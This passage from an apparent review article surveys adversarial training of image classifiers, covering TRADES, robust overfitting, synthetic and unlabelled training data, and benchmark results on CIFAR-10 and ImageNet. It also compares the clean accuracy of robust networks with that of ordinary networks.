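| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy changed by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β.

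With a wide network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under PGD, where the network from Mądry's group reached 47.04%. AutoAttack later reduced the TRADES network's accuracy under attack to about 53%. Talluri cites newer work showing that TRADES can mask gradients with some choices of β, batch size and learning rate, so networks trained with it still need testing with a strong attack.

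### Robust overfitting

Some of TRADES's apparent advantage came from when its designers stopped training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the PGD training of Mądry's group on CIFAR-10 and tested the network throughout. They reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at fixed points, as most practitioners do. Shortly after the first reduction, at epoch 100, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2%, but it rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

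They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks can also fit their training images perfectly, but their test error usually keeps falling or stays level, so practitioners train them for as long as they can. In adversarial training, the extra epochs lastingly reduce the network's resistance to attacks on new images. Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step ones. A network with robust overfitting still resists multi-step attacks on its training images, but its resistance on new images gradually declines.

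The next table shows how much robust accuracy the networks lost between their best epoch and the end of training.

| Dataset | Norm and limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
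| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

TRADES overfits in the same way. Its designers had reported a robust error of 43.4%, while Rice and colleagues measured 44.1% at its best point in training and 50.6% at the end. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, had a similar error of 43.2%. Rice and colleagues chose these stopping points using the test images, which makes the measured errors slightly too low for both methods. They concluded that early stopping alone can match nearly all the improvements over PGD training that had been reported for newer methods.

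Several standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping, including penalties on the weights, masking out parts of the training images and blending pairs of images. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only adding unlabelled data could beat early stopping, although its results varied a great deal from one epoch to the next.

Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which Rice and colleagues had not. On CIFAR-10 it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.58% to 52.32% and cut the gap in accuracy between attacked training images and attacked test images from 43 points to 26. It did not help PGD training, whose robust accuracy fell slightly from 43.51% to 43.07%. These figures were measured against a PGD attack of only ten steps.

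Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that much of the damage comes from training images that the network finds hard to learn, such as untypical or mislabelled ones. An attack makes these images even harder. In logistic regression, an image's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 minus the probability of its correct label. If an attack lowers the score by 1, the pull rises from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy image with a starting score of 4, and from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard image with a starting score of 1.

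Lee and colleagues followed the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images in CIFAR-10. After the learning rate fell, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test images began to drop. Robust accuracy on the easy images barely changed. They infer that the network was memorising the hard images. Removing hard images from the later part of training improved robust test accuracy, and by more than it improved clean accuracy in an ordinary network. This result supports their explanation more strongly than the timing alone.

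Since nobody knows in advance how many images to remove, they propose keeping them all and using softer labels for the harder ones. The target probability on those images is then below 1, so training pushes the network less towards memorising them.

### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The theory and the overfitting experiments both pointed to more training images. Labels are expensive, but a robust network mostly needs to learn that nearby images belong together, and the second term of TRADES does not use the label at all. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a large web collection to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 first guesses a label for each picture, and the robust network then trains on both sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a general form of this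 method, called robust self-training. Simplified, and combined with TRADES, it is

minimise (1 − w)·(average TRADES loss on labelled images) + w·(average TRADES loss on images with guessed labels)

where w sets the weight of the extra pictures. Some of the guessed labels are wrong, but the ordinary network is right often enough for the extra pictures to help.

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues kept the extra pictures and made the network much larger. They also tested the network with a running average of its weights from many training steps. This weight averaging smooths out the effect of the last few batches and reduces robust overfitting. Robust accuracy was about 66% with the extra pictures and 57% without them, so the extra data added nearly nine points even with a large network.

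The extra pictures came from outside CIFAR-10. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues replaced them with 50 million images generated by a diffusion model that had seen only the 50,000 training images, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. The generated images contain no information about the world beyond what was in the training set or the design of the diffusion model. The bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved for their Gaussian problem covers this case too, since it applies to any procedure that starts from n real images, including one that generates more. The gain therefore suggests that earlier training left much of the information in the 50,000 images unused. The generated images probably help because a network cannot memorise pictures it sees only once or a few times.

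In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. They used these scaling laws to divide a given amount of computation more efficiently, and their best network reached about 74% robust accuracy. In the same year, Amini and colleagues improved a network of the same size with MeanSparse, a change made after training. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which removes small changes caused by an attacker.

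The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, or at the nearly identical limit of 0.031.

| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, weight averaging | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Images from a diffusion model | 93.3% | 70.7% |
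| 2024 | Design based on scaling laws | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Most groups changed several things at once, which makes the effect of each change hard to isolate, but clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy in every step from 2019 to the scaling study. In TRADES, a higher β raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy when the network and data stay the same. Better data and larger networks improved both, which supports the view of Yang and colleagues that much of the early loss of clean accuracy came from the training methods. The gains do not refute the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because an ordinary network trained on the same data would probably still be more accurate on clean images.

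Bunzel, who examined all of RobustBench's networks in 2026, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust one for CIFAR-10 at this limit. MeanSparse leads the scaling study by less than two points. It makes parts of the network flat, which can weaken the gradient there, so an attack designed for it might reduce that lead.

### A predicted ceiling, and people's answers

Bartoldson and colleagues surpassed the previous best result using 20% less computation to train and 70% less to classify an image. But their scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and they consider it impractical to get far beyond 74% by scaling up present methods. The prediction extends a curve well past the data used to fit it. It also assumes the training method stays the same, though the rise from 57% to 71% without outside pictures took only three years and depended on a new source of training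 images.

They also ran a small study in which people labelled the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate from the answers that people would also reach only about 90% accuracy on the attacked test set. Many of the images that people got wrong no longer showed the original object clearly. A perturbation of 8/255 is therefore large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 pictures appear to show, although RobustBench chose its limits to prevent this. A classifier that keeps the original label for such a picture counts as robust even though a person would disagree with it.

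This does not conflict with the findings of Yang and colleagues, who measured distances between existing photographs. An attacked image can be ambiguous without being close to any photograph of another class.

Salvatore and colleagues write that after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. If people classify 90% of these images correctly, as estimated, the best network is about 15 points behind them and 25 points behind a perfect score. However, the attacks were designed to fool a network, so the 90% doesn't measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

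### ImageNet and training on web images

Adversarial training on ImageNet improved slowly because each image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so every attack step takes correspondingly more computation. The best network that Rice and colleagues trained in 2020 had a robust accuracy of 37.3% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Bunzel reports that the 30 ImageNet networks in RobustBench, which date from 2019 to 2024, average 46.69% at the same limit.

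In 2024, Zeyu Wang and colleagues scaled up training much further, using more than a billion web images with captions. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training with small images and weak attacks, then finished with full-size images and stronger attacks. Their largest network, a vision transformer, reached a robust accuracy of about 71% on ImageNet, which they report as 11.4 points above the previous record. The increase again came from combining more data with a larger network, so it does not show how much either would have improved accuracy alone.

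### The gap to ordinary networks

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Bunzel collected these figures in VanillaBench, mostly from published results. The next table gives the average difference in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks, in percentage points. When no figure existed for exactly the same architecture, Bunzel used one for a related architecture. The last column excludes those cases.

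| Dataset and limit | Networks compared | Average difference | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The drop in ordinary accuracy is greatest on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and they are more alike. The best ordinary network of any design labels 99.50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and robust networks at 8/255 average 12 points less. That larger gap reflects both the accuracy lost to robustness and the advantages of newer and bigger designs.

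The averages also include networks from as early as 2018 and overstate the current loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust networks at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. Bunzel uses 95.34% for an ordinary network of one common large design, so the gap between the most robust networks and ordinary networks of similar design may be only about two points. But that figure comes from a smaller network of the same family, trained without generated images. A fair comparison would require an ordinary network trained with the same architecture and the same extra images as the robust one, and VanillaBench has no such pairs.

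The text of VanillaBench gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but some of its captions give 64%. The error does not affect the differences in clean accuracy.

MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, loses the least clean accuracy at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 95.23%, 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary network. The ordinary classifier can use fragile features on clean images, while the robust one limits the errors an attack causes. An attacker who knows the design can attack both classifiers together, so the system's robust accuracy depends on how well it handles images on which they disagree.
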